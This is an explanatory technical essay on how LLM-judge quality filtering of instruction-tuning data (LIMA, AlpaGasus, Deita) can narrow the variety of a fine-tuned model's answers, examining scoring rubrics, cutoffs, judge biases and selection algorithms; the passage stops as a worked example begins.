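# Quality filtering of instruction data and its effect on the variety of a model's answers

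## Instruction tuning, imitation and the idea of data quality

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. It starts from a base model, a network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, but it may just as readily continue with more questions or the rest of an imagined forum page. Developers therefore collect demonstrations, which are instructions paired with example answers, and train the model further to give those answers high probability. This is usually called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT.

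The model imitates its demonstrations, so developers choose them carefully. Many score each demonstration with a judge, usually another language model, and discard those below a cutoff; AlpaGasus is an early example. They do this to remove wrong and careless answers, but the judge might also give a low score to a correct answer written in an uncommon way. A model that imitates the remaining demonstrations might then answer in a narrower range of ways than people do.

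### Where demonstrations come from

Two datasets from the spring of 2023 show the main sources, people and other models.

For the first dataset, databricks-dolly-15k, the software company Databricks invited its employees to write prompts and answers in eight categories, including brainstorming, classification, summarization and an open-ended free-form category. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company asked all 5,000 employees; thousands took part and produced just over 15,000 records. Each record holds an instruction, a response and a category label, plus a reference passage from Wikipedia where the task needs one. Databricks told the writers not to use generative AI for either the instruction or the response. It kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish, and concedes that this may have reduced rigour.

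Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) trained Alpaca on data generated by another model. They showed 175 instruction-answer pairs written by people to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as examples, and had it generate more instructions with answers. This produced about 52,000 distinct instructions for less than $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on the generated data, which took three hours. When the five student authors compared answers blind, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

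Alpaca also copied the style of its teacher, text-davinci-003. Its answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attribute to the teacher's own short answers. SFT does not separate an answer's content from its style, so the model learns length, tone and layout along with the facts. The answers from Dolly's thousands of writers, who worked from loose guidelines, presumably vary far more than those of a single teacher model. Some of that variation is sloppiness, and some is the ordinary variety in how people write.

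### What the training loss rewards

Suppose the dataset holds $N$ demonstrations, each a prompt $x_i$ with an answer $y_i$, and write $q_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. SFT looks for the parameters that minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log q_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \log q_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

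The second form breaks each answer into tokens. At every position $t$, the model predicts the next token of the example answer from the prompt and the tokens before it. A small loss means that the model assigns high probability to the example answers, so minimising the loss is maximum-likelihood estimation. As Ermon and Grover explain in *Deep Generative Models*, the average over the dataset stands in for the average over the unknown distribution that the data came from, which can't be computed directly.

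We write that unknown distribution as $p(y \mid x)$, which is how often the chosen writers (or teacher model) would give answer $y$ to prompt $x$. For a fixed prompt, the expected loss splits into two parts.

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of the data}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)}$$

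The entropy depends only on the data, so training can reduce only the second part, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Malkin (2026) gives this result as Gibbs' inequality in *Distribution approximation*.

Some invented numbers show what this rewards. To the prompt "What should I cook tonight?", say 70% of writers answer pasta, 20% curry and 10% leftovers. Four models would incur these losses (natural logarithms):

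| Model's probabilities for pasta, curry, leftovers | Expected loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| one third each | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | infinite |

The model that nearly always recommends pasta does worse than the one that picks at random, even though pasta is the most popular answer. This is because the logarithm produces a large penalty each time the data contains an answer to which the model gives almost no probability. Researchers call this behaviour mode-covering, where a mode is a cluster of common answers. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q_\theta\,\|\,p)$, averages over the model's own answers instead of the data's, and would be only 0.36 for the pasta model.

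So a model that fits the data well also has to vary about as much as the data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, put a number on this using the collision probability $C$, the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt coincide. For the writers above it is 0.54, and for the model in the third row it is 0.96. They prove that

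$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)},$$

and the same bound holds if one replaces exact coincidence with a similarity score between 0 and 1. The bound is informative only when the divergence is below 1, because $C$ itself cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. For a survey answer one token long that is a modest demand. For an essay it is a severe one, since the divergence adds up over the tokens: an average excess loss of 0.01 per token over 300 tokens already comes to 3.

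### One answer per prompt

A model's answers can vary in two senses. Within-prompt diversity is how much its answers to the same prompt differ, such as the names it gives when asked ten times to name a new bakery. Across-prompt diversity is how varied the tasks, topics and answers are over a whole set of prompts, which might include requests for a bakery name, a limerick and a summary of a lease. A model can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a model that always suggests "The Golden Crust" and always writes the same limerick will still give very different answers to different requests.

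Instruction datasets usually contain one answer per prompt. Alpaca pairs each of its distinct instructions with one output, and Databricks asked employees who answered a colleague's question to rephrase it first. Such data has across-prompt diversity but no within-prompt diversity, even where the people who produced it would have given many different answers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that the standard loss is poorly suited to open-ended tasks because it raises the probability of the observed answer at the expense of every alternative, including good ones. In their example of a single training step, a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the demonstration contains the third. The step raises the third token's score by an amount proportional to 0.8 and lowers the others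 in proportion to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. If the demonstration reads "I like coffee", the step lowers the score of "tea" as well as those of nonsensical words. If the data contain only one answer to a prompt, the loss keeps falling until that answer has all the probability.

The KL argument and the account by Li and colleagues are both right, but the first concerns the whole distribution behind the data and the second concerns one prompt with one recorded answer. Generalisation connects them, because any variety a model learns for one prompt has to come from the demonstrations for similar prompts. Suppose a dataset contains 500 requests for advice, 350 answered with bulleted lists and 150 with plain paragraphs, and nothing in the requests indicates which format will follow. A model that has not memorised the individual pairs minimises its loss by starting a list about 70% of the time when it receives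 a new request for advice. Without the 150 paragraphs, it would minimise its loss by always starting a list.

Real training only approximates this. The outcome also depends on how much the model memorises and on how the base model behaved beforehand. Skobelev and colleagues show that SFT on a finite sample can leave a model either less or more varied than its target. Losing variety also does not always harm the user. *SED-SFT* (2026) proposes a training method meant to protect diversity, but acknowledges that preserving it is pointless on some tokens and that trying to do so there may reduce accuracy.

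### LIMA and the case for few, good demonstrations

In May 2023, the usual approach was still to collect demonstrations in bulk. In *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on only 1,000 demonstrations. Human raters found the model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons, and generally preferred them to those of an Alpaca-style model of the same size trained on 52 times as many demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues explained the result with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of good demonstrations should be enough.

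*ABC Align* (2024), a project to fit models to one organisation's AI principles, builds on LIMA and credits it with early evidence that thousands of curated examples can be enough. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction for scientists, still teaches the same lesson and describes the examples as fewer but more diverse.

That description fits LIMA's prompts, but Zhou and colleagues wanted the answers to be "stylistically aligned with each other". They wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, many opening with some acknowledgment of the question, and reported that this consistent format generally improved performance in preliminary experiments. They also lightly edited some of the 50 examples they took from an existing collection to match this style. Another 400 answers came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They took the top answer to each question,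 required a score of at least 10 from the site's users, and dropped any answer that was shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or dependent on other answers.

Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of quality by training one smaller model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones, then having ChatGPT grade their answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher. But the filter applied both quality and style rules, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the style rules. Two further comparisons favoured varied prompts over volume. Stack Exchange data gave better results than how-to articles from wikiHow, whose prompts are all of one kind, and making the filtered set up to 16 times larger brought no improvement. In these experiments they sampled five answers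 to every test prompt and reported the average grade, which does not show whether the five differed or were near copies.

As training went on, Zhou and colleagues saw perplexity rise on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples, meaning that the model became worse at predicting what people had written there. Over the same period, ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher grades. A model's grades from a judge can therefore improve while its fit to human answers gets worse. The rise in perplexity does not show that the model's answers were growing more alike, because overconfidence can also raise perplexity.

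A judge's approval is also not always a sign of correctness. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-style model got a significant number of mathematics questions wrong, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, still preferred its answers more often. A judge's rating of quality can evidently depend heavily on presentation.

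### House style and the answers outside it

The answers a judge scores highly share a house style, meaning a certain tone, length, layout and choice of content. LIMA's reply to a parent whose gifted six-year-old daughter finds the other children boring is a good example. It opens by complimenting the daughter, gives a bulleted list of suggestions with a short explanation of each, and ends with encouragement.

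Another parent might have replied in three sentences that their son was the same, that a chess club with older children fixed it within a month, and that this was worth trying before anything else. This answer is acceptable but unusual, because it is correct and does what the user asked but departs from the house style. LIMA's rules for Stack Exchange answers would have excluded it for its length and its use of the first person. It also commits to one suggestion where the list gives several, so a filter that looks only at form can remove a kind of advice.

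Filtering out unusual answers may produce a uniform assistant, because the training loss rewards a model for matching the answers that remain. A filter can have this effect only if its judge gives unusual answers lower scores, and even then the fine-tuned model may keep habits that the demonstrations lack. Zhou and colleagues screened first-person answers out of their Stack Exchange data, yet they print a reply from LIMA about quieting a neighbour's barking dog that begins by claiming personal experience with the drug it recommends. The first-person voice may have come from pretraining or from the rest of the 1,000 examples, some of which were stories.

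## How AlpaGasus keeps only high-scoring demonstrations

People put a good deal of work into writing and selecting LIMA's thousand demonstrations. Soon afterwards, *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to do the selecting. Checking by hand is expensive, and Chen and colleagues add that people may miss a strong teacher model's errors because its wrong answers are fluent too. The researchers had ChatGPT score all 52,002 demonstrations in the Alpaca dataset, discarded those below a cutoff, and fine-tuned LLaMA on the 9,229 that remained. The resulting model is also called AlpaGasus.

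### From scores to a training set

Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT a rating prompt containing the instruction, any accompanying input, and the answer. They asked it to write a score from 0 to 5 for one dimension on its own line, and then an explanation. They chose "accuracy" as the dimension because they thought it was close to what people expect of an answer. The prompt didn't define accuracy or describe what separates a 4 from a 5. ChatGPT scored in half-point steps, although the prompt didn't require them.

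ChatGPT writes the score before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have influenced the score. The explanation is still the best clue to why an answer lost marks, but it may only be a justification for a score already given.

Write $V$ for the full dataset, $G(x)$ for the score of demonstration $x$, and $\tau$ for the cutoff. The filtered dataset is then

$$S = \{x \in V : G(x) \ge \tau\}.$$

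Chen and colleagues looked at the distribution of scores and set the threshold $\tau$ at 4.5, which kept 17.75% of the data. The rule applies to each demonstration separately, regardless of how many similar ones have already passed. Because Alpaca has one answer per instruction, rejecting an answer also removes its instruction.

Most of the rejected demonstrations missed the cutoff by half a point. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues lowered the cutoff to 4.0 and kept about 39,000 demonstrations. Since scores are given in half-point steps, about 30,000 demonstrations must have scored exactly 4.0, which is more than half of the dataset and about 70% of those originally rejected. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of the Alpaca data has quality problems, but in the examples they print, ChatGPT's explanations for a 4.0 describe the answer as accurate or mostly accurate.

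AlpaGasus kept Alpaca's training settings of three passes through the data in batches of 128. With fewer examples, training took about 220 updates instead of 1,200, and the 7B model finished in 14 minutes instead of 80.

### Other datasets and another judge

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with different data, a different dimension and a different judge. The table shows how GPT-4 compared each filtered 7B model with one trained on all of the same dataset, using four sets of test instructions.

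| Change from the main experiment | Demonstrations kept | Result against the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,229 of 52,002 | better on all four test sets |
| "Helpfulness" instead of "accuracy" | about 2,000 of 52,002 | better on three |
| Claude 2 as judge instead of ChatGPT | about 8,000 of 52,002 | better on three |
| GPT-4's answers to Alpaca's instructions | 13,721 of about 52,000 | better on two, about level overall |
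| Dolly's human-written answers | 2,996 of about 15,000 | better overall |

The fourth row is odd if the scores measure correctness, because GPT-4 was the strongest model of its day, yet ChatGPT, a weaker one, scored about three quarters of GPT-4's answers below 4.5. The filter also removed four fifths of Dolly's demonstrations, which were all written by people, though the prompt describes every answer as an AI assistant's. The share kept also depends heavily on the cutoff because the scale is coarse. Claude 2 gave only whole-number scores, and Chen and colleagues suggest a wider scale for finer distinctions.

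### What the filtered models gained

The test instructions came from four earlier projects on instruction-following models: 252 from Self-Instruct, 218 from WizardLM, 180 from Koala and 80 from Vicuna. For each instruction, GPT-4 scored two models' answers together, giving each a score from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Language models used as judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so Chen and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders. They counted a win only if AlpaGasus won both times, or won once and drew once.

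AlpaGasus beat Alpaca by this measure on all four test sets, at both 7B and 13B. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 demonstrations drawn at random from Alpaca's data, which suggests that the gain did not come from shorter training alone. A smaller dataset was not an advantage in itself. When Chen and colleagues trained models on random portions of the kept data, 9,000 demonstrations did better than 6,000 or 3,000, and about 6,000 were enough to match Alpaca.

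The model trained with the cutoff at 4.0 kept the 30,000 demonstrations that scored 4.0 and narrowly missed AlpaGasus's cutoff. It beat the model trained on the full dataset on Koala and WizardLM, showed no advantage on Vicuna and Self-Instruct, and did worse than AlpaGasus. Removing those demonstrations therefore raised GPT-4's ratings of the model. But GPT-4's instructions name level of detail as a criterion, and ChatGPT most often cited a lack of detail when it gave a 4.0, so the higher ratings may simply reflect a preference for detail that both judges share. Chen and colleagues partly addressed this with a second evaluation prompt that told GPT-4 to disregard length, and AlpaGasus stayed ahead on every test set.

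Three people also compared the 13B versions of AlpaGasus and Alpaca on 160 prompts, 40 from each test set, and a majority vote settled each comparison. AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Chance alone would produce a margin this large among the 96 untied prompts only about three times in a thousand. The guidelines asked participants to consider whether an answer was comprehensive, as well as relevant, coherent and accurate, so fuller answers had an advantage here too.

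Scores on benchmarks with fixed correct answers depend less on taste. Chen and colleagues used four: BBH for reasoning, DROP for reading comprehension, HumanEval for programming, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Model and training data | BBH | DROP | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all 52k | 33.01 | 25.87 | 11.69 | 40.86 |
| 7B, filtered 9k | 33.76 | 26.03 | 12.20 | 38.78 |
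| 7B, random 9k | 31.89 | 25.88 | 11.59 | 36.93 |
| 13B, all 52k | 38.67 | 33.84 | 15.74 | 47.89 |
| 13B, filtered 9k | 38.92 | 34.40 | 15.86 | 46.12 |
| 13B, random 9k | 38.60 | 33.40 | 15.24 | 44.98 |

The filtered data did better than the full data on three of the four benchmarks, each time by less than a point. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the 7B model's gain over random selection there is one more problem solved. On MMLU the full data did better by about two points at both model sizes, the largest gap between filtered and full data in the table. The filtered data still did better there than a random set of the same size, which suggests that the deficit came from how many demonstrations the filter removed rather than which ones.

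Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, later applied the AlpaGasus rule to a pool of 300,000 demonstrations, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a newer base model. The model trained on the filtered data averaged 58.1 over five benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for random selection and 57.7 for the whole pool. Neither paper's tests compare a model's answers with one another, so they cannot show whether filtering made the answers more alike.

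### What fell below the cutoff

Chen and colleagues print a few dozen lines of scored examples from Alpaca and Dolly. These are some of the shorter ones.

| Request | Answer | Score | Main point in ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First president of the United States | "George Washington" | 5.0 | correct |
| Translate "Bonne chance" | "Good luck." | 5.0 | correct |
| What is a bicameral legislature? | "A legislative body comprised of two separate chambers." | 4.0 | accurate, but no further information or examples |
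| At least seven crops grown in California, as bullet points | artichokes, almonds, plums, cherries, garlic, apples, pears | 4.0 | accurate, but many other crops grow there |
| When is tax day? | typically April 15 or later | 4.0 | accurate, but silent on weekends and holidays |
| How to make spiced chai | stresses cardamom and loose black tea | 2.5 | no instructions |
| Best workout in the world | "Walk. Just walk as much as you can." | 2.0 | not necessarily the best, and not specific |
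| Design a company logo | no output | 2.0 | nothing to assess |

Some of these rejections are plainly right. A model that imitated the logo example would learn to return nothing, and the chai answer leaves the user without a recipe. Alpaca contains similar failures, such as a request for a poster that received the reply "No output required." ChatGPT gave that reply 2.5 because it judged it halfway between completely inaccurate and completely accurate, but the cutoff still removed it.

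The answers that scored 4.0 are harder to fault. They lost points for incompleteness, although the dimension being rated was accuracy. The definition of a bicameral legislature is correct, and ChatGPT described it as concise and clear but noted that it could have said more. The list of crops contains seven entries, the minimum requested, in the requested format. All seven grow in California, though any such list could be criticized for omitting other crops. Longer answers lost points for the same reason. A full paragraph comparing commercial and investment banks scored 4.0, partly because it lacked more specific examples.

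Short answers scored well when the question left nothing to add. "George Washington" fully answers a question about who the first president was, whereas a definition can always be followed by an example. The pattern was not consistent, though. A two-sentence definition of the software tool Jenkins scored 5.0 without an example, and a long answer on why the sky is blue scored 4.5 and was described as somewhat lengthy. A filter based on these scores would therefore keep some short answers.

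The advice to walk is the clearest case of an acceptable but unusual answer. The request was for an opinion, so accuracy hardly applies, and the writer gave one by recommending walking, and a lot of it. Many doctors would be content with that. Some users would find it too curt, but it received the same score as the example with the missing logo. The answer "Yes." to whether Seattle is a nice place to live scored 2.5. It is harder to defend, because the request included a long passage about the city and the writer didn't use it.

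ChatGPT also misread some answers. Asked to classify a banana as animal or vegetable, text-davinci-003 had written, "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." ChatGPT gave this answer a score of 2.0. It wrote in its explanation that a banana counts as a vegetable, but that the answer had classified it as an animal. The answer is clumsily worded, but it gives the same classification as ChatGPT.

In one explanation, ChatGPT objected to content simply because it was unusual. The request was for a list of non-alcoholic drinks, and the answer gave seventeen, with milkshakes listed twice. ChatGPT noted the repetition and added that some of the drinks, including kombucha and aloe vera, may be less commonly consumed than others, although the request didn't ask for common drinks. A better objection would have been that kombucha usually contains a little alcohol. The list scored 4.5 and stayed in the dataset,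 but a similar deduction would have excluded an answer that had already lost half a point for something else.

Chen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the scores, not as a random sample, so the examples show that the filter discards some correct and adequate answers but not how often. The rate matters because 30,000 demonstrations scored 4.0. If a third of them were as sound as the definition of a bicameral legislature, the filter would have discarded more good answers than it kept.

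### The uneven loss of code

The filter removed a larger share of coding demonstrations than of the dataset as a whole. Chen and colleagues counted 718 demonstrations containing the words Java, Python, C++ or C# before filtering and 85 after. If the filter had kept them at the average rate, about 127 would have remained. Their share of the dataset fell from 1.4% to 0.9%.

This may have affected the model. On the WizardLM test set, which sorts its instructions into 29 skills, the 7B AlpaGasus did at least as well as Alpaca on 22 but worse on the other seven, including code generation. Chen and colleagues attribute the weakness in code to the lost demonstrations and advise keeping a balance between categories. Their HumanEval results do not fit this explanation well, because the filtered model scored slightly higher than the model trained on the full dataset, but the difference is too small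 to be conclusive. The counts also don't show whether the rejected code was bad. Text-davinci-003 may have made more mistakes in programs than in prose, in which case a good filter should remove a larger share of the programs. Either way, the effect on across-prompt diversity is the same, because the filter removed the programming tasks along with the answers.

### How often filters reject good examples

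To measure wrongful rejection, people would have to check a random sample of the rejected examples. No such audit appears to exist for AlpaGasus. The audit closest in design is in *RARE* (2026), which describes a benchmark for systems that retrieve documents. Eight researchers checked the verdicts of two language-model filters, using the same rubric as the model. Out of 120 rejected items per filter, they judged 51 acceptable for the first and 59 for the second, so between 42% and 49% of these rejections were mistaken. *RARE* defends this as a deliberate choice, since a flawed question does more damage to a benchmark than a missing one. The items were test material, not demonstrations, and people may disagree less about whether a question is logically sound than about whether an answer is good.

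Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, could count mistaken rejections without human raters because their questions had known answers. Their judges supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and training favours those that earn points. They set each of four judges to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers. The judges then accepted between 54% and 92% of the right answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13% to 45% of those about former states. One judge gave the answer "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic but rejected it because the judge's cutoff was above 0.98. Like the answers scored 4.0 in AlpaGasus, this was a good answer that a strict cutoff excluded despite its high score.

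Adding more judges did not help. When one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer "I don't know" for at least 89% of the former capitals it had previously got right, including ones that never appeared in training. A filter on demonstrations is unlikely to have the same effect. In Yue and Vance's set-up, a rejected answer gets a lower reward than "I don't know", so training pushes the model away from it, whereas a filter only leaves the answer out of the training data. But the experiment shows that a judge's mistakes can concentrate on one kind of question, which an overall error rate would hide.

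Most checks on actual fine-tuning data have not tested whether filters reject good examples. *Dual Optimal* (2026) audited a sample of the examples that its filter had accepted, which can reveal bad examples the filter kept but not good ones it rejected. Its results hint at overstrictness, since the auditing model reported more faults than the human annotator on all nine criteria. *RIME* (2026), on automated music production, reports that a language-model judge rejected 4,856 of 25,000 training plans and sorts the rejections by the judge's own reasons. Those reasons, like ChatGPT's explanations, do not establish that the judge was right.

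A judge can also be far too lenient. For *AttackQA* (2024), a set of cybersecurity questions and answers, people had marked 26 examples in a validation set as inadequate. GPT-4o found two of them, and Llama 3 70B found none. After the developers fine-tuned Llama 3 on human ratings, it caught more of the bad examples but also rejected some good ones, which they accepted in order to get a cleaner dataset. How many good examples a filter discards depends on the judge and on how strict its users make it, so a figure from one filter is weak evidence about another.

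A low score also doesn't always mean that the judge thought an answer was wrong. For their own selection method, Pang and colleagues had models rate demonstrations from 0 to 5 for rarity, complexity and informativeness. GPT-4o-mini gave "15% of 100 is 15" a 1, which is defensible under that rubric because the sum is neither rare nor complex. Its score of 3 for "50% of 300 is 150" is harder to explain. Pang and colleagues estimate that most of GPT-4o-mini's errors are between neighbouring scores. If ChatGPT's errors were similar, they would have mattered a good deal for AlpaGasus, because its cutoff fell between two neighbouring scores and more than half the dataset had the lower one.

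Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, used the same rubric on a pool of about 300,000 demonstrations that includes Alpaca and Dolly. They set aside the 123,786 that scored 2 or less, and note that nobody had independently verified the scores. GPT-4o-mini then combined and rewrote these into 54,888 new demonstrations. Models trained on the new demonstrations did better on average than models trained on the entire pool, so the low-scoring data evidently held something useful. The experiment does not show whether the original answers were acceptable, since a model had rewritten them. The rewriting may even reduce variety, because it puts the information into GPT-4o-mini's phrasing.

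### A cutoff at full marks

AlpaGasus kept answers that had lost half a point. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) used a filter that allows no deduction. They were studying how to add knowledge from new documents to an assistant, and they filtered the questions used to test the assistant, not its training data. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored each question and reference answer for accuracy (up to 3 points), relevance (2), clarity (2) and usefulness (3), and they kept only pairs that received all 10 points. They had adapted the prompt from a toolkit for producing synthetic data, and it still defines usefulness as value for model learning. If the same rule were applied to demonstrations, it would discard a correct answer that lost one point for clarity.

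The filter reduced one set of questions about an IBM technical manual from 425 to 313, and another from 2,269 to 1,554. The removed question-answer pairs that Bhushan and colleagues print were rightly removed. In one, the question asks about a program's memory and processor use, and the answer says that neither was specified. Three experts also labelled 100 pairs from before the filtering and found 24 ill-formed, meaning vague, incomplete or unintelligible without their context. The filter had caught 17 of these, or about 71%.

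Bhushan and colleagues do not report how many sound pairs the filter removed, but the number can be roughly estimated from their figures. If the filter treated the labelled pairs like the rest, it would have rejected about 29 of the 100, including 12 sound ones. About four in ten rejections would then have been mistaken, which is close to the rate in *RARE*. This estimate relies on a small sample and assumes that the labelled pairs were typical.

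## How Deita ranks demonstrations and spreads the selection

AlpaGasus's judge gave more than half of the Alpaca data the same score, and the method did not check whether the demonstrations it kept resembled one another. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tried to fix both problems in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* with a method called Deita (Data-Efficient Instruction Tuning for Alignment). They trained two small models to give finer scores, one for the quality of an answer and one for the complexity of an instruction. They then went through the demonstrations from the highest combined score to the lowest, skipping any that closely resembled one they had already taken.

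### Training the two scorers

Liu and colleagues began with 2,000 demonstrations drawn at random from Alpaca. To build the quality scorer, they had ChatGPT improve each answer through five successive rewrites, giving six versions including the original. ChatGPT then ranked and scored the six versions in a single prompt. Finally, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B to predict these scores from an instruction and its answer.

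They built the complexity scorer in the same way, except that ChatGPT rewrote the instruction. In each round it made the instruction harder by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones, or requiring more reasoning steps. ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5 and could give a 6 to an instruction too complex for it to answer.

The small models kept the cost down because ChatGPT had to score only about 12,000 versions for each scorer, and LLaMA could then score hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. Liu and colleagues also tested rival methods that need ChatGPT to score every demonstration, but they could afford to score only 50,000 that way.

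### Why side-by-side ranking separates similar answers

A judge that scores answers one at a time has to use a scale whose points are undefined, and most competent answers look like a 4.5. Showing the judge several versions together lets it compare them directly, and because all the versions concern the same request, differences in subject can't affect the ranking. Liu and colleagues print four cases in which ChatGPT scored successive versions both separately and together.

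| Request | How the versions change | Scored separately | Scored side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of a book about a 1940s political movement | answer grows from a sentence to a long paragraph | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Three new lines for a poem | answer grows from three lines to nine | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Birthday wish for an animal lover | instruction becomes longer and more ornate | 8, 8, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
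| Rating of a pizzeria | instruction becomes longer and more demanding | 4, 8, 8, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The separate scores are out of 5 for answers and out of 10 for instructions. Ranking clearly spreads the scores out, but the wider spread does not always reflect quality. In the first case, the user asked for a title. The version that scored 2 gives one in 28 words, while the version that scored 5 takes about 120, mostly calling the book comprehensive, valuable and a must-read, and drops the first half of the title. In the second case, the user asked for three lines, but the answer with three lines scored 2 and the one with nine scored 5. Giving every version 4.5 was arguably fairer.

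The complexity scores have a similar problem. The last version of the birthday request received a 6, the score for instructions that are too complex to answer. It asks for "felicitations" and suggests including personal memories, but the task is still to write a birthday message.

These are only four cases, which Liu and colleagues chose to show how the two kinds of scoring differ, but they suggest how the scorer learned to rate ordinary answers. An original Alpaca answer was always ranked against five versions that ChatGPT had tried to improve, so it would usually place near the bottom even if nothing was wrong with it. In an example from the documentation for the released code, hkust-nlp's *Deita* (2023), the instruction asks for a word to describe a user interface with helpful tooltips, and the quality scorer gives the answer "User-friendly or intuitive UI" a score of 2.02.

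### What the rewriting prompt counts as better

The quality scorer learns to tell improved answers from unimproved ones, so the instructions for improving them largely define "quality". Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make answers more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed, but not to correct mistakes. ChatGPT may still have ranked versions with false statements lower, but the rewriting was not designed to produce pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong.

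To limit padding, the rewriting prompt tells ChatGPT to avoid becoming verbose and to add only 10 to 20 words each round. Five rounds can still add 50 to 100 words, which is a lot for an answer that began with 28. Later versions are therefore usually longer as well as better, and a model trained on their scores can learn to reward length. In one of the tests described below, choosing the longest answers worked almost as well as using the quality scorer.

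Creativity is the only item on the list that might favour an acceptable but unusual answer. It seems to have had little effect in the poem example, where the winning version has a sunrise, birdsong and the beauty of nature. The parent's three-sentence recommendation of a chess club would probably get a low score too, because it is relevant and helpful but short on detail. The obvious way to add depth is to offer more suggestions, which would turn the reply into the kind of list that LIMA produced.

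### The selection algorithm

Each demonstration has a quality score $q$ and a complexity score $c$, and Deita multiplies them to get

$$s = q \times c.$$

Multiplying the two scores puts simple requests at a disadvantage. An excellent answer to an easy question, with $q = 5$ and $c = 1$, gets 5, while a middling answer to a hard one, with $q = 3$ and $c = 4$, gets 12. Long conversations have an advantage because Deita scores the complexity of each turn separately and adds the results. Five easy exchanges with a complexity of 2 each have a total complexity of 10, which is higher than any single instruction can receive.

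The selection then proceeds as follows.

1. Sort the whole pool by $s$, highest first.
2. Take the next demonstration and find the most similar one among those already selected.
3. If the two are too similar, skip the new one. Otherwise, add it to the selection.
4. Stop when the selection reaches the budget, such as 6,000 demonstrations.

Deita measures how similar two examples are by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with related content tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. Liu and colleagues computed the embeddings with LLaMA 13B.

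Deita's printed rule for spreading the selection appears to be the wrong way round. The stated aim is to keep demonstrations unlike those already selected and reject near copies, but the rule adds a demonstration if $d < \tau$, where $d$ is the cosine distance from the demonstration to its nearest neighbour in the selection and $\tau = 0.9$. Cosine distance is normally 1 minus cosine similarity, so a near copy has a distance close to 0 and would pass, while a demonstration unlike all the others could fail.

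The hkust-nlp documentation confirms the cosine measure and the default threshold of 0.9 but doesn't give the direction of the comparison. Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, a reimplementation by a company that makes data tools, reverses the inequality and keeps a demonstration if its distance is at least 0.9. This fits the aim of the step but is extremely strict, because a distance of 0.9 means a similarity of only 0.1. Given that aim and the size of the threshold, $d$ is most likely actually a similarity. The printed inequality would then be correct, and the rule would skip demonstrations whose similarity to an earlier choice is 0.9 or more. The examples below assume this interpretation.

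### Five demonstrations

Suppose a developer has five demonstrations and a budget of three. All the numbers here are invented.

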